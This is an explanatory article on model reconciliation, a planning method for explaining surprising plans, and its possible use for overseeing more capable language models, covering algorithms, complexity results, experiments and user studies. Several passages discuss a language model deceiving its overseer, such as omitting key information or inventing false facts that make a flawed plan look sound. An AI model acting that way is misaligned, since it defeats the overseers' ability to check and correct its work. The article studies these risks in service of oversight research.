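# Model reconciliation as a way to oversee more capable language models

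## What is model reconciliation, and how could it help people oversee language models?

Model reconciliation is a method for explaining an AI system's decisions to a person who finds them surprising. It comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal. A plan often looks wrong to people because they misunderstand the task or don't know enough about it. The system looks for the facts they are missing and gives them enough of those facts for the plan to make sense. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for robots and planning software. The idea may also matter for language models, because people increasingly have to approve plans, code and answers that they cannot fully check.

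### Planning models and plans

A planning model, unlike a language model, is a formal description of a task. It lists facts that can be true or false, such as "the block is at location 1". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the action can happen) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). The model also gives a starting state and a goal, which is the set of facts that must hold at the end. Researchers usually write planning models in a standard notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

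A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal without violating any precondition. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a sequence that fails is assigned infinite cost. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. Optimality depends on the model, so changing one precondition may make a different plan optimal.

The 2017 paper illustrates this with the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and an adjustable torso. The robot has to carry a block from one place to another. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its optimal plan is therefore to pick up the block, tuck, drive and put the block down. A person who does not know about this requirement expects the robot to pick up the block and drive off, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. Telling the person that the robot can drive only with its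 arm tucked is enough to explain the plan.

This example involves two models. The agent's model, written M^R in the planning papers, contains the facts, actions, costs and goals on which the agent bases its choices. The overseer's model, written M^H, is what the overseer believes the agent's model to be. A model update is a fact that an explanation adds to the overseer's model or removes from it. A full reconciliation ends when the agent's plan is also optimal in the overseer's updated model, usually long before the two models are identical.

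The overseer's model of the robot can be wrong about the robot's abilities, the current state of the world or the goal the robot is pursuing. It doesn't describe what the overseer wants. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) presents a framework with six types of model, which separates a person's beliefs about the agent from the person's own view of the task. This separation matters for oversight because an explanation can convince an overseer that a plan is the best route to the agent's goal even when the overseer would reject the goal itself.

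### Acting as expected, or explaining

A system whose best plan would surprise its overseer can either keep the plan and explain it, or switch to one the overseer already expects, which planning researchers call an explicable plan. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, sets two conditions for an explicable plan. It must reach the goal in the system's own model, though it need not be the lowest-cost way to do so, and its cost in the overseer's model must be close to that of the best plan there. The Fetch cannot do what its overseer expects, because driving with the arm out breaks a precondition in its own model.

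Other settings leave a real choice. The running example in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* is a robot that searches a damaged building for a commander outside, whose map dates from before the disaster. Where a wall has collapsed and opened a shortcut, the robot can take the longer corridor that the commander expects, which costs time. Or it can use the shortcut and report the collapse, which costs the commander's attention. The planner can trade the two costs off by choosing the plan π and the explanation E that minimise

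|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*)

Here |E| is the number of updates in the explanation, C(π, M^R) is the cost of the plan in the agent's model, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The plan must also be optimal in the overseer's model after the updates. Raising α shifts the choice from plans that conform to the overseer's expectations towards efficient plans that need more explaining. Conforming plans also have a drawback for supervision, because an overseer who sees only expected behaviour never learns where the agent's knowledge differs from their own.

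### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully evaluate themselves. The problem already arises in training, because developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which evaluators watching a video sometimes believed that a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

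*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposed remedies, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own outputs. Many language models also write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that precedes the answer or action, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. The literatures on AI oversight and planning have had little contact. *Confirmation bias* does not list model reconciliation, and Lang and Forré cite none of the planning papers, although their proposal to model what evaluators believe an AI system did is similar to reconciliation.

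The planning roles carry over easily to language models, with the model as the agent and the person who approves its plan, code or answer as the overseer. Suppose a coding agent is asked to add a feature and first proposes to rewrite a function that seems to work. The overseer sees needless risk and is about to refuse. But the agent has read a file that the overseer hasn't, which shows that the billing software calls the same function and would break without the rewrite. A reconciling explanation would state that fact and little else. The overseer could confirm it in a minute, with much less work than retracing the whole plan. The method is appealing for oversight because it could replace one hard judgement about a plan with a few easier judgements about particular facts.

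### Four assumptions

The 2017 method assumes that the agent's model is explicit, that the overseer's model is known, that the overseer can plan as well as the agent, and that every update is true of the agent's model. These assumptions are workable for a robot with a hand-written task description, but each is harder to justify for a more capable language model.

In the 2017 paper, both models are PDDL files, so a program can compare them item by item. A language model's knowledge is stored in a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody can print out the preconditions and costs behind a given answer. The closest substitute is what the language model writes about its own reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes limits at each link in the chain from internal computation to written reasoning to an outside monitor.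 Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) that systems trained on data develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms. A system that outperforms people in some field may well rely on concepts they have no words for.

The agent also needs to know what the overseer already believes before it can decide which facts to state. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn this, but they assume the person's model is known so they can focus on generating explanations. A language model has to guess from the conversation and from what it has learned about people in general. A wrong guess is hard to detect. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* suggests that a robot can infer that its model of the person is wrong when its explanation doesn't satisfy them, but an overseer who accepts the explanation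 anyway gives no such signal. The more the agent knows that the overseer doesn't, the more facts could be the one the explanation needs.

The 2017 definitions assume that the person can plan as well as the machine. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats limited computing power as a separate source of confusion, because a person with the right model may still be unable to find the plan or verify that it is optimal. For example, two people can accept the same mathematical axioms while only one of them can follow the proof. Of the four assumptions, equal planning ability conflicts most directly with scalable oversight, which concerns people who cannot fully evaluate the work.

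The last assumption is that the agent's explanations are truthful. The 2017 algorithm cannot misstate the agent's model, because it considers only changes that bring the overseer's model closer to it. But the agent's model may not match the world. If the robot's map is wrong, a "true" update will pass the error on. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that a planner without this constraint could give explanations that it knows to be false. Language models have no comparable constraint on what they write, and training from human feedback rewards sentences that satisfy the reader. A more capable model would presumably also be better at finding a false claim that makes a bad plan look good.

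### From planners to language models

Much of the work after 2017 relaxed these assumptions, most often the one about the overseer's model. By 2018 researchers could compute a single explanation that works for several possible user models, a method that *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers. Others estimated the user's model from the alternative plan the user asked about. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) replaced the explicit user model with a simple predictor of whether a person who has received certain information would still find a step puzzling. According to the 2020 survey, the resulting explanations may satisfy users without being true.

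The method also spread beyond planning. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) restates it in logic. When a conclusion follows from the agent's knowledge base but not from the person's, the task is to find a part of the agent's knowledge that makes the conclusion follow for the person too. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about the person's beliefs but still treats the agent's knowledge as the ground truth. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) approximates the person's model from a dialogue in which the person and the agent both make arguments.

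Language models were first used in this work to interpret between people and machines. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that one side starts out right. When a person interrupts a robot, a language model works out from the remark which of the two lacks information and which fact is missing. The robot's model is still a PDDL file. The team proposes an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but reports no results.

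*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a wheelchair with a robot arm. When a user asks why the robot cannot do something, a small language model searches the robot's records for the mismatch: an object the robot does not know or cannot see, an action it has not learned, or an unmet precondition. The user can then correct the robot, for example by telling it that a drawer it lists as open is closed. In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 79% of the time. Many errors came from odd labels. For example, the robot listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a glossary of such terms raised accuracy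 on unmet preconditions from 79% to 92%.

One of the researchers and the same language model assigned these scores, and the team ran no user study. A more relevant result for oversight is that the language model did considerably worse on every test without access to the robot's records. Its explanations were good because it could look up an explicit model of the agent, and no such record exists when the language model is itself the agent.

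In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) also used language models as the interface to a formal planner. The language models answered users' questions about conflicts between goals, and a user study compared this interface with fixed templates. The planner again produced the plans under discussion.

The closest proposal for explaining a language model itself comes from outside planning research. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that language models build a picture of what a user understands and use it to teach the user how the model works, as a good teacher would with a student. The paper also warns that this approach depends on a cooperative model and may suit high-stakes safety work poorly, because a deceptive model could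 leave out important information.

### Tests of reconciliation as oversight

A search of arXiv preprints up to early December 2026 found no experiment that directly tests model reconciliation as a way to oversee a stronger language model, though it could have missed work published only elsewhere. Two related lines of research give some idea of what such a test might find, and neither is encouraging.

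One concerns consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to questions from a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate than under debate, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy resembles reconciliation without the truth requirement, so the result suggests that this requirement is important.

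The other concerns language models' explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, before and after they saw its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. These were ordinary self-explanations, not based on a computed set of updates, and better-targeted ones might help more. But a test of reconciliation would have to rule out a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

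Such a test would first measure what people believe about a task, then show them a stronger model's plans for it, some sound and some flawed. It would compare how well people judge the plans when given updates that fill gaps in their beliefs and when given ordinary explanations of the same length. Better judgment would mean approving more sound plans and fewer flawed ones, since an explanation that raises approval of both has only made people more trusting.

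## What is a minimal explanation, and how is one computed?

A minimal explanation is the smallest set of facts that makes the agent's plan look optimal to the overseer. Whether a fact belongs in the set depends on what else the overseer believes, so a program has to try combinations of facts instead of picking them one at a time. Chakraborti and colleagues made this possible in 2017 by breaking each planning model into separate statements. A program can then explain a plan by searching for the fewest edits to the overseer's statements that make the plan look optimal.

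### The model reconciliation problem

Each statement takes one of six forms: a fact f holds at the start (init-has-f), the goal includes f (goal-has-f), an action a requires f (a-has-precondition-f), a makes f true (a-has-add-effect-f), a makes f false (a-has-del-effect-f), or a has a certain cost. Γ(M) is the set of all statements that describe a model M.

A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan π*, the agent's model M^R and the overseer's model M^H. The plan is optimal in the agent's model, so its cost there, C(π*, M^R), equals C*(M^R), where C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in model M. The same plan may fail in the overseer's model, or cost more than the best alternative.

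Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, define an explanation as a pair of sets: the statements E⁺ that the overseer should add and the statements E⁻ that the overseer should drop. Both must bring the overseer's model closer to the agent's:

E⁺ ⊆ Γ(M^R) \ Γ(M^H)

E⁻ ⊆ Γ(M^H) \ Γ(M^R)

The backslash means "without", so the overseer may add only statements that are in the agent's model but not their own, and drop only statements that are in their own model but not the agent's. The updated model M̂ contains the statements (Γ(M^H) \ E⁻) ∪ E⁺. The explanation is valid if C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂), that is, if no plan has a lower cost in the updated model than the agent's plan π*. Each edit adds or drops one statement, so two models that differ in n statements allow 2ⁿ candidate explanations.

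The 2017 definition was looser. It accepted any set of true edits that narrowed the cost gap between the agent's plan and the best plan in the overseer's model, and treated full optimality as a further requirement.

The definition also assumes that both models use the same action names. The overseer may be wrong about what "tuck" does but can recognise tucking when it happens. If the overseer's model includes an action that the agent cannot perform, the agent's model can include a dummy version whose preconditions never hold. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) uses this method to keep the two models' lists of actions comparable.

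### What a good explanation requires

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements:

- Completeness: the agent's plan is optimal in the overseer's updated model, so the overseer cannot think of a better one.
- Conciseness: the explanation contains few updates. The number of updates is only a rough measure of how hard an explanation is to take in, since one fact may be much harder to grasp than another.
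- Monotonicity: the explanation stays complete whatever further true updates the overseer receives. Formally, the plan must be optimal after every set of true updates that includes the explanation.
- Computability: the agent can work the explanation out in reasonable time.

A complete explanation need not be monotonic. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of physics teaching, where pupils learn Newton's laws at school and relativity only at university. Newton's laws are enough to answer the questions pupils ask at school. Monotonicity is a stronger guarantee, but it covers only true updates, so even a monotonic explanation can fail if the overseer later picks up a false belief about the agent.

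These requirements conflict, and the paper defines four types of explanation that settle the conflict differently.

A plan patch explanation lists every difference that concerns an action in the plan. It is easy to compute but can miss the reason for the confusion. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes that a robot can slide a block across the floor in one step. The robot's plan doesn't include sliding, so a plan patch doesn't correct this belief, and the overseer still prefers the impossible shortcut.

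A model patch explanation lists every difference between the two models. It is always complete and monotonic because it gives the overseer the agent's own model, but it may be very long.

A minimally complete explanation (MCE) is the smallest set of true updates that makes the plan optimal in the overseer's model. A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) is the smallest set of true updates that makes the plan optimal in that model and keeps it optimal whatever further true updates are added. An MME therefore has at least as many updates as an MCE.

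| Type of explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model patch | yes | no | yes | yes |
| MCE | yes | yes | no | ? |
| MME | yes | yes | yes | ? |

The ratings come from the 2021 paper, which did not settle the two entries marked with a question mark. The "yes" for the conciseness of plan patches is generous, because in the 2017 experiments these patches often contained every difference between the models.

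Showing the overseer that the plan works is enough only if none of the overseer's remaining mistaken beliefs makes a rival plan look better. In the damaged building, the commander may learn that a collapsed wall has opened the robot's shortcut but still believe in an even shorter route that rubble now blocks. The explanation then has to mention the rubble too. If the blocked route looks longer than the shortcut, an MCE leaves out the rubble, and the commander still thinks the route is open. Such omissions can do harm when the overseer cares about something that the agent's goal ignores.

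### The Fetch example in full

The Fetch robot shows how an MCE and an MME can differ. Its model has separate actions for tucking the arm and for crouching, which lowers the torso. The overseer is unaware of three facts:

- T: moving requires a tucked arm.
- C: moving requires a lowered torso.
- L: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Let every action cost 1. The robot's plan costs 4, and the plan the overseer expects, which leaves out the tucking, costs 3. Three differences give eight possible explanations, including the empty one.

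| Facts the overseer learns | Lowest cost in the overseer's model | The robot's plan in that model | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | works, costs 4 | no |
| T | 4 | works, costs 4 | yes |
| C | 4 | fails | no |
| L | 3 | works, costs 4 | no |
| T and C | 5 | fails | no |
| T and L | 4 | works, costs 4 | yes |
| C and L | 4 | works, costs 4 | yes |
| T, C and L | 4 | works, costs 4 | yes |

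T is the only fact that makes the plan optimal on its own, so it is the MCE. But suppose the overseer later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they expect the robot to tuck and crouch as separate steps, at a total cost of 5. The robot's plan now seems to leave out a necessary step, so T no longer explains it, even though both facts are true.

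Chakraborti and colleagues give C and L together as the MME. An overseer who knows both facts can also learn T without affecting the plan's standing. The table shows that T and L together pass the same test with the same number of facts, so this problem has two MMEs. There are two because tucking puts the arm in the required position and also lowers the torso, and either effect is enough to justify the step. Both MMEs need L, because without it the plan fails once the overseer learns C.

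The MCE is part of one of these MMEs but not the other. So a program that has already given the overseer an MCE may not be able to reach the MME it has computed just by adding a few facts. There can also be more than one MCE, if several facts would each justify the same step on their own.

Another weakness of the pair C and L is that, in the overseer's updated model, the robot could also pick up the block, crouch, move and put it down, at the same cost of 4. The robot's plan still counts as optimal because no plan has a lower cost, but this alternative ties with it. In reality the alternative fails because the arm is still out. An MME can thus ensure that the overseer keeps accepting one plan and still leave them with a dangerous misunderstanding of the robot.

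### Searching for an MCE

The search for an MCE starts from the overseer's model and moves towards the agent's. It keeps a queue of candidate models, ordered by how many updates each has received:

1. Put the overseer's unchanged model in the queue.
2. Take out a candidate with the fewest updates.
3. Use a planner to find the lowest cost of any plan in that candidate. If the agent's plan achieves this cost, stop and return the updates made so far.
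4. Otherwise, make a new candidate for each remaining difference, by adding one missing statement or removing one false one. Put those that the search has not seen before in the queue and return to step 2.

The search tests all explanations with one update before any with two, so the first one that works has the fewest possible updates. In the Fetch example, it tests the unchanged model and then at most three single updates before it finds T. If some updates are harder to explain than others, researchers can give them a higher weight without changing the algorithm.

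Chakraborti and colleagues add a rule for choosing among candidates with the same number of updates, which prioritizes updates about actions in the agent's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the overseer. An update can close the gap between the two plans only if it makes the agent's plan work or cost less, or makes the other plan fail or cost more, and updates about actions in neither plan can't do this. The rule can save time, but it does not help in the Fetch example because all three differences concern actions in the robot's own plan.

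### Searching for an MME

An MCE search can stop at the first model that works. An MME has to withstand every true fact that it leaves out, so its search starts from the agent's model, where the overseer knows everything, and looks for the largest set of facts that the explanation can safely omit:

1. Start with all the differences explained.
2. Withhold one fact at a time and check that the agent's plan is still optimal.
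3. If it is not, record that omission as unsafe and skip every larger omission that contains it.
4. If it is, try withholding one more fact.
5. When no candidates remain, take the largest safe omission. The MME consists of all the other facts.

An omission is safe only if every smaller omission within it is also safe. Otherwise the overseer could learn some of the omitted facts and find that the plan no longer made sense. For the Fetch, an explanation can omit T alone or C alone, but not L. It also cannot omit both T and C, because an overseer who knows only L sees no reason to tuck. The largest safe omission is therefore one fact, either T or C, which gives the two MMEs in the table.

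The MCE search takes longest when the explanation must be long, because it has to reject all the shorter ones first. The MME search takes longest when the explanation can be short, because it has to check so many combinations of omitted facts.

### The 2017 experiments

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (planetary exploration) and Logistics (delivering packages). They created each overseer's model by randomly removing preconditions and effects from the agent's model, so the simulated overseers lacked some facts but held no invented ones. The MCE times below are for the search with the priority rule.

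| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total differences | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Facts in plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Facts in MCE | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Facts in MME | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find MCE | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |
| Seconds to find MME | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |

How many differences a minimal explanation can leave out depends on the task. In Rover it left out at least eight of the ten, but in Logistics it left out at most one, because nearly every difference affected the plan. Requiring monotonicity often didn't make the explanation longer. The MME was the same size as the MCE in all eight Rover and Logistics problems, though in BlocksWorld it needed one to three more facts. When the sizes are equal, every MME is also an MCE, but an MCE search may still return a different set of the same size that later facts can undo.

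Computing time was a larger problem. In one Rover problem, the MCE and the MME each contained a single fact, but the program took about 13 seconds to find the MCE and more than an hour to find the MME. In Logistics the MME search was faster, because in most problems withholding any single fact broke the plan and the search could stop almost immediately. The priority rule reduced MCE times in BlocksWorld by about 30% to 66% and made little difference in the other two domains.

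A separate BlocksWorld test, with newly generated models for the overseer, measured how MCE search time grows with the number of differences. The four problems took between 2 and 18.5 seconds at 3 differences; 6 to 110 seconds at 5; 7 to 607 seconds at 7; and 48 to 6,850 seconds, or nearly two hours, at 10. A modern computer would run the searches faster than the 2017 hardware used in the test, but the rate of growth would be the same.

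The MME search saves some work by skipping omissions known to be unsafe. On four BlocksWorld problems with 10 differences each, it examined 128, 64, 32 and 32 of the 1,024 possible models. The MMEs had 3, 4, 5 and 5 facts, so they left out 7, 6, 5 and 5. The numbers of models examined equal 2⁷, 2⁶, 2⁵ and 2⁵, so the search apparently had to check every combination of the facts that it could leave out.

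### Why the problem is hard

Until 2022, nobody had established whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. Sreedharan and colleagues settled the question for MCEs by studying the problem of deciding whether, given two models, a plan and a number k, there is a valid explanation with exactly k updates.

Without the limit on size, the answer is always yes, since the agent can list every difference. Making that list takes time proportional to the size of the models. With the limit, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as it can check a filled-in Sudoku grid. An explanation is harder to check. There must exist a set of updates such that every shorter plan fails in the updated model. The need to rule out every shorter plan puts the problem on the higher level, because no single piece of evidence shows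 that they all fail.

Sreedharan and colleagues show how to translate any such explanation problem into a logical formula of the form "there exist values X such that for all values Y ...", which is the standard Σ₂ᵖ problem. They also show how to translate formulas of that kind into explanation problems. The second translation means that any fast general method for finding minimal explanations would also solve every problem in the class quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This result concerns the worst case, so many instances may still be easy.

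### Cheaper tests and narrower questions

The slowest step in the MCE search is finding the best plan in each candidate model. Chakraborti and colleagues propose an approximate MCE that saves time by replacing this step with three quick tests, which give a weaker guarantee. First, the agent's plan must reach the goal in the updated model. Second, either its cost must be lower than before, or the plan the overseer expected must now fail. Third, each of its actions must achieve something that a later action or the goal needs. Every optimal plan passes the third test, because dropping an action that achieves nothing would lower the plan's cost, but some plans that are not optimal also pass.

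In BlocksWorld and Rover, the approximation returned explanations of the same size in about the same time. In two Logistics problems, it took 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100, but returned three facts where the true MCE had five. An explanation smaller than the MCE cannot be complete, so in those two cases the overseer could still have found a better-looking plan. The tests don't search the updated model for better plans, and they don't always rule out even the plan the overseer first expected.

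The overseer can also narrow the question by naming an alternative. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues describe explanations that only have to show that the agent's plan costs no more than the alternatives the overseer has raised. This suits the way people ask questions, since the person supervising the coding agent would probably ask "Why not leave that function alone?" rather than ask for proof that no better plan exists. When the overseer names only a few specific plans, the program can calculate the cost of each directly instead of searching for the best possible plan. But the overseer may have to ask about one alternative after another, and the explanation doesn't rule out a better plan that they didn't think of.

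### Explanation as logic

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* restates the problem in logic. It looks for the smallest set of the agent's statements that the person must add to their knowledge base (a set of logical statements) to reach the agent's conclusion. A planning problem can be put in this form by fixing a maximum plan length and translating the actions at each time step into logic.

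The method avoids testing every small combination by learning from its failures. Suppose the agent knows that a or b is true, that b implies c, that b implies d, and that c and d are both false. It follows that a is true. The person knows only that c is false. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It tries the empty explanation, which fails. It then finds a set of statements that every successful explanation must draw from. Here that set contains only "a or b", since nothing else points to a.
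2. It tries "a or b" alone. This fails because b could still be true. To rule b out, an explanation needs "b implies c" or "b implies d", so the program records that pair as a second set.
3. It chooses the smallest group of statements that includes at least one from each recorded set. If it picks "a or b" and "b implies c", it succeeds, because the person already knows that c is false.
4. If it picks "b implies d" instead, it fails, because the person doesn't know that d is false. It records another set, "b implies c" or "d is false", and the next choice has to be the right one.

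A hitting set is a group that includes at least one member of every recorded set. When a candidate fails, the program also rules out every other candidate that lacks the same statements, so it may find the answer after testing relatively few. If the two knowledge bases contradict each other, the program first removes a minimal set of the person's conflicting statements.

The example also shows that an explanation can be shorter when it takes the person's knowledge into account. The reconciling explanation needs only two statements, while one drawn from the agent's knowledge alone would need three, such as "a or b", "b implies c" and "c is false". *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* calls this second kind a monolithic explanation.

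In experiments on planning problems, the hitting-set method was much faster than the 2017 search when explanations were long or the models differed a lot. It also worked on logic problems unrelated to planning, so it is relevant to an overseer who wants to know why an answer is right rather than why a plan is best. The problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the worst case.

### Explanation as a contest between planners

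Almost a decade after the first algorithm, most methods still relied on blind search. In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) describe the available shortcuts as rudimentary and translate the whole task into planning problems that existing planners can solve.

Stackelberg planning has two players, a leader who acts first and a follower who responds. When model reconciliation is translated into this form, the leader chooses up to k updates to the overseer's model and then carries out the agent's plan. The follower stands in for a sceptical overseer who can check every alternative, and wins by showing that the plan fails in the updated model or by finding a shorter plan that reaches the goal. Updates that leave the follower no way to win are a valid explanation.

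Their other translation uses fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes and the solution must succeed whichever one occurs. Here, the outcomes represent the possible shorter plans. FOND planning is harder in general than Stackelberg planning, but researchers have spent longer improving its software. In preliminary tests, the Stackelberg translation clearly outperformed the FOND one. Sreedharan and Bercher present the translations as a foundation rather than as the fastest solver, and expect them to speed up as planners improve.

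Differences in preconditions, effects and goals can all provably be converted into differences in the starting state. Each precondition, effect and goal gets an extra fact that determines whether it applies, so the two models differ only in which of these facts are true at the start. A method that can explain differences in the starting state can therefore explain the other kinds too.

### Explaining why no plan exists

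Some planning tasks, called hybrid systems, involve both discrete steps and quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge. A chapter of *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses reconciliation to explain why a task has no solution when the person thinks it is possible.

Its main example is a warehouse robot carrying a box across a grid of cells. The person doesn't know that some cells are blocked, or that oil on the floor of others makes the robot use power twice as fast. The program checks each route the person might expect and reports the first blocked step, if there is one. If no step is blocked, it checks whether the battery would last in the person's own model, and ignores the route if it wouldn't. For the remaining routes, it writes the robot's battery and movement limits as linear equations and inequalities, then extracts a minimal set that cannot all hold at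 once. This set identifies the stretch of the route where the robot runs out of power.

Explaining one route took about 0.2 seconds on average. Explaining why no route works was much harder, because the program had to refute every route. In one warehouse problem, a limit of 7 steps allowed 3 candidate routes, and the program took about a second. With a limit of 10 steps, there were 64 routes and the program took 3 seconds. With a limit of 15, there were 98,862 routes and it took more than three and a half hours. In that last case, it found 3 blocked steps and 41,513 infeasible stretches of route. The method finds a minimal conflict for each route but does not look for the shortest explanation of the whole task. Here, that explanation might be that certain cells are blocked and others have oil on the floor.

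### From ten differences to thousands

The 2017 experiments tested at most 10 differences. A capable language model and its overseer might differ on thousands of facts relevant to a large piece of software or a scientific question. How well the searches would work in that case depends on how many of those facts the plan relies on.

If the plan relies on very few of the differences, as in Rover, finding an MCE may still be feasible. Among 1,000 differences there are 1,000 possible explanations of one fact, about 500,000 of two facts and 166 million of three. At one second per test, a blind search would take 17 minutes to test the single facts, about six days for the pairs and a little over five years for the triples. A good rule for choosing likely facts first could shorten this considerably. An MME of three facts would leave out 997, and if the BlocksWorld pattern held, the search would have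 to examine 2⁹⁹⁷ combinations, a number with about 300 digits, unless it could show in advance that large groups of facts don't affect the plan. The explanation the system can feasibly compute is therefore the MCE, which a later true fact may invalidate.

If the plan relies on most of the differences between the models, as in Logistics, even a minimal explanation is too long to be useful. Logistics explanations contained at least 80% of the differences, so if there were 1,000 differences, the same share would be 800 facts. User studies have tested explanations of a few facts, not hundreds. The system would have to divide the plan into parts or describe it at a more general level, and even if an explanation makes each part look optimal, the whole plan may not be.

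A language model could skip the search and propose the facts that seem most relevant. A separate planner could then check whether the proposal is complete and reject it if another plan still looks better. This check takes one test of optimality, which is far easier than finding the smallest complete set. But the planner would need the overseer's model in explicit form to run the test, and the agent's model to confirm that the proposed facts are true.

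## How do people respond to reconciliation explanations in user studies?

A planner can prove that an explanation makes a plan optimal in a formal model of the overseer, but only a study with people can show whether a real overseer who learns the same facts will also judge the plan optimal. In the few studies so far, most participants understood the explanations, found them helpful and said they trusted the robot more afterwards. There is much less evidence that explanations help people catch bad plans, because the main study included no plans that would fail or false explanations.

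Chakraborti and colleagues ran the two main studies, which they released in 2018 and published in 2019. Both use the earlier example of a robot in a damaged building and a commander outside with an outdated map. The robot's map and the commander's map differ on where rubble blocks the way, so each model update corrects a map, such as "this corridor is clear". Participants worked with maps on paper or on a screen, not with a physical robot. The researchers chose this setting because people can read a map without training. They thought a logistics task would need experts.

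### How people explain a plan to a teammate

In the first study, participants took the robot's place. Each saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's faulty map. They had to mark changes on the faulty map that would convince the teammate that the plan worked and that no better one existed. Each participant did this for 12 plans. Twelve people received only these instructions, and the researchers also asked another ten to use as little information as possible. The participants were students who answered a departmental email and received $10 each. The researchers discarded the data of five more who had misunderstood the instructions.

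The researchers then compared each person's explanations with those the algorithms would have produced. The unconstrained group mostly marked every difference between the two maps, which amounts to a model patch explanation. The group asked to be brief mostly produced minimally complete explanations (MCEs). Few people in either group gave plan patches, which can leave an alternative plan looking better than the one being explained.

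Chakraborti and colleagues expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, but this prediction failed. They suggest this was because the maps had few enough differences to list and nobody was short of time. The result supports MCEs as a good match for what people do when communication is limited, but it doesn't show that people naturally regard the shortest explanation as the best.

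The researchers showed participants how to annotate a map before they began, so the study can show only which corrections people chose, not whether they would have explained a plan by correcting beliefs unprompted. Most participants agreed that map updates were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that updates were sufficient, and many added written comments. The group asked to be brief was less confident than the other group.

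Some of these additions went beyond the 2017 theory. A few participants compared the plan with particular routes the teammate might expect, and some worked through the costs of the alternatives. Others left out facts the teammate could work out by watching. If the robot drives through a corridor that is blocked on the commander's map, the commander can infer that the corridor is clear. Such omissions shorten an explanation given after the event, but they don't help an overseer who has to approve a plan before the system carries it out.

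### How well people judge the robot's plans

In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander in a browser game. Each worked through the same 12 maps as in the first study, knowing that the robot's map might differ from the one on the screen. The robot proposed a route, and the player had to say whether it was optimal or merely good enough to reach the goal. A player who was unsure could pass or ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to the map.

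| Player's choice | Points |
|---|---|
| Judge the plan correctly | +50 |
| Judge the plan incorrectly | −20 |
| Ask for an explanation | −5 |
| Pass | 0 |
| Accept a plan that cannot work | −400 |

The last penalty never applied, because every plan in the game worked. The researchers announced it to discourage players from gambling on plans they didn't understand. Players received $10 for taking part and a bonus of up to $10, which was paid in full if they scored at least 540.

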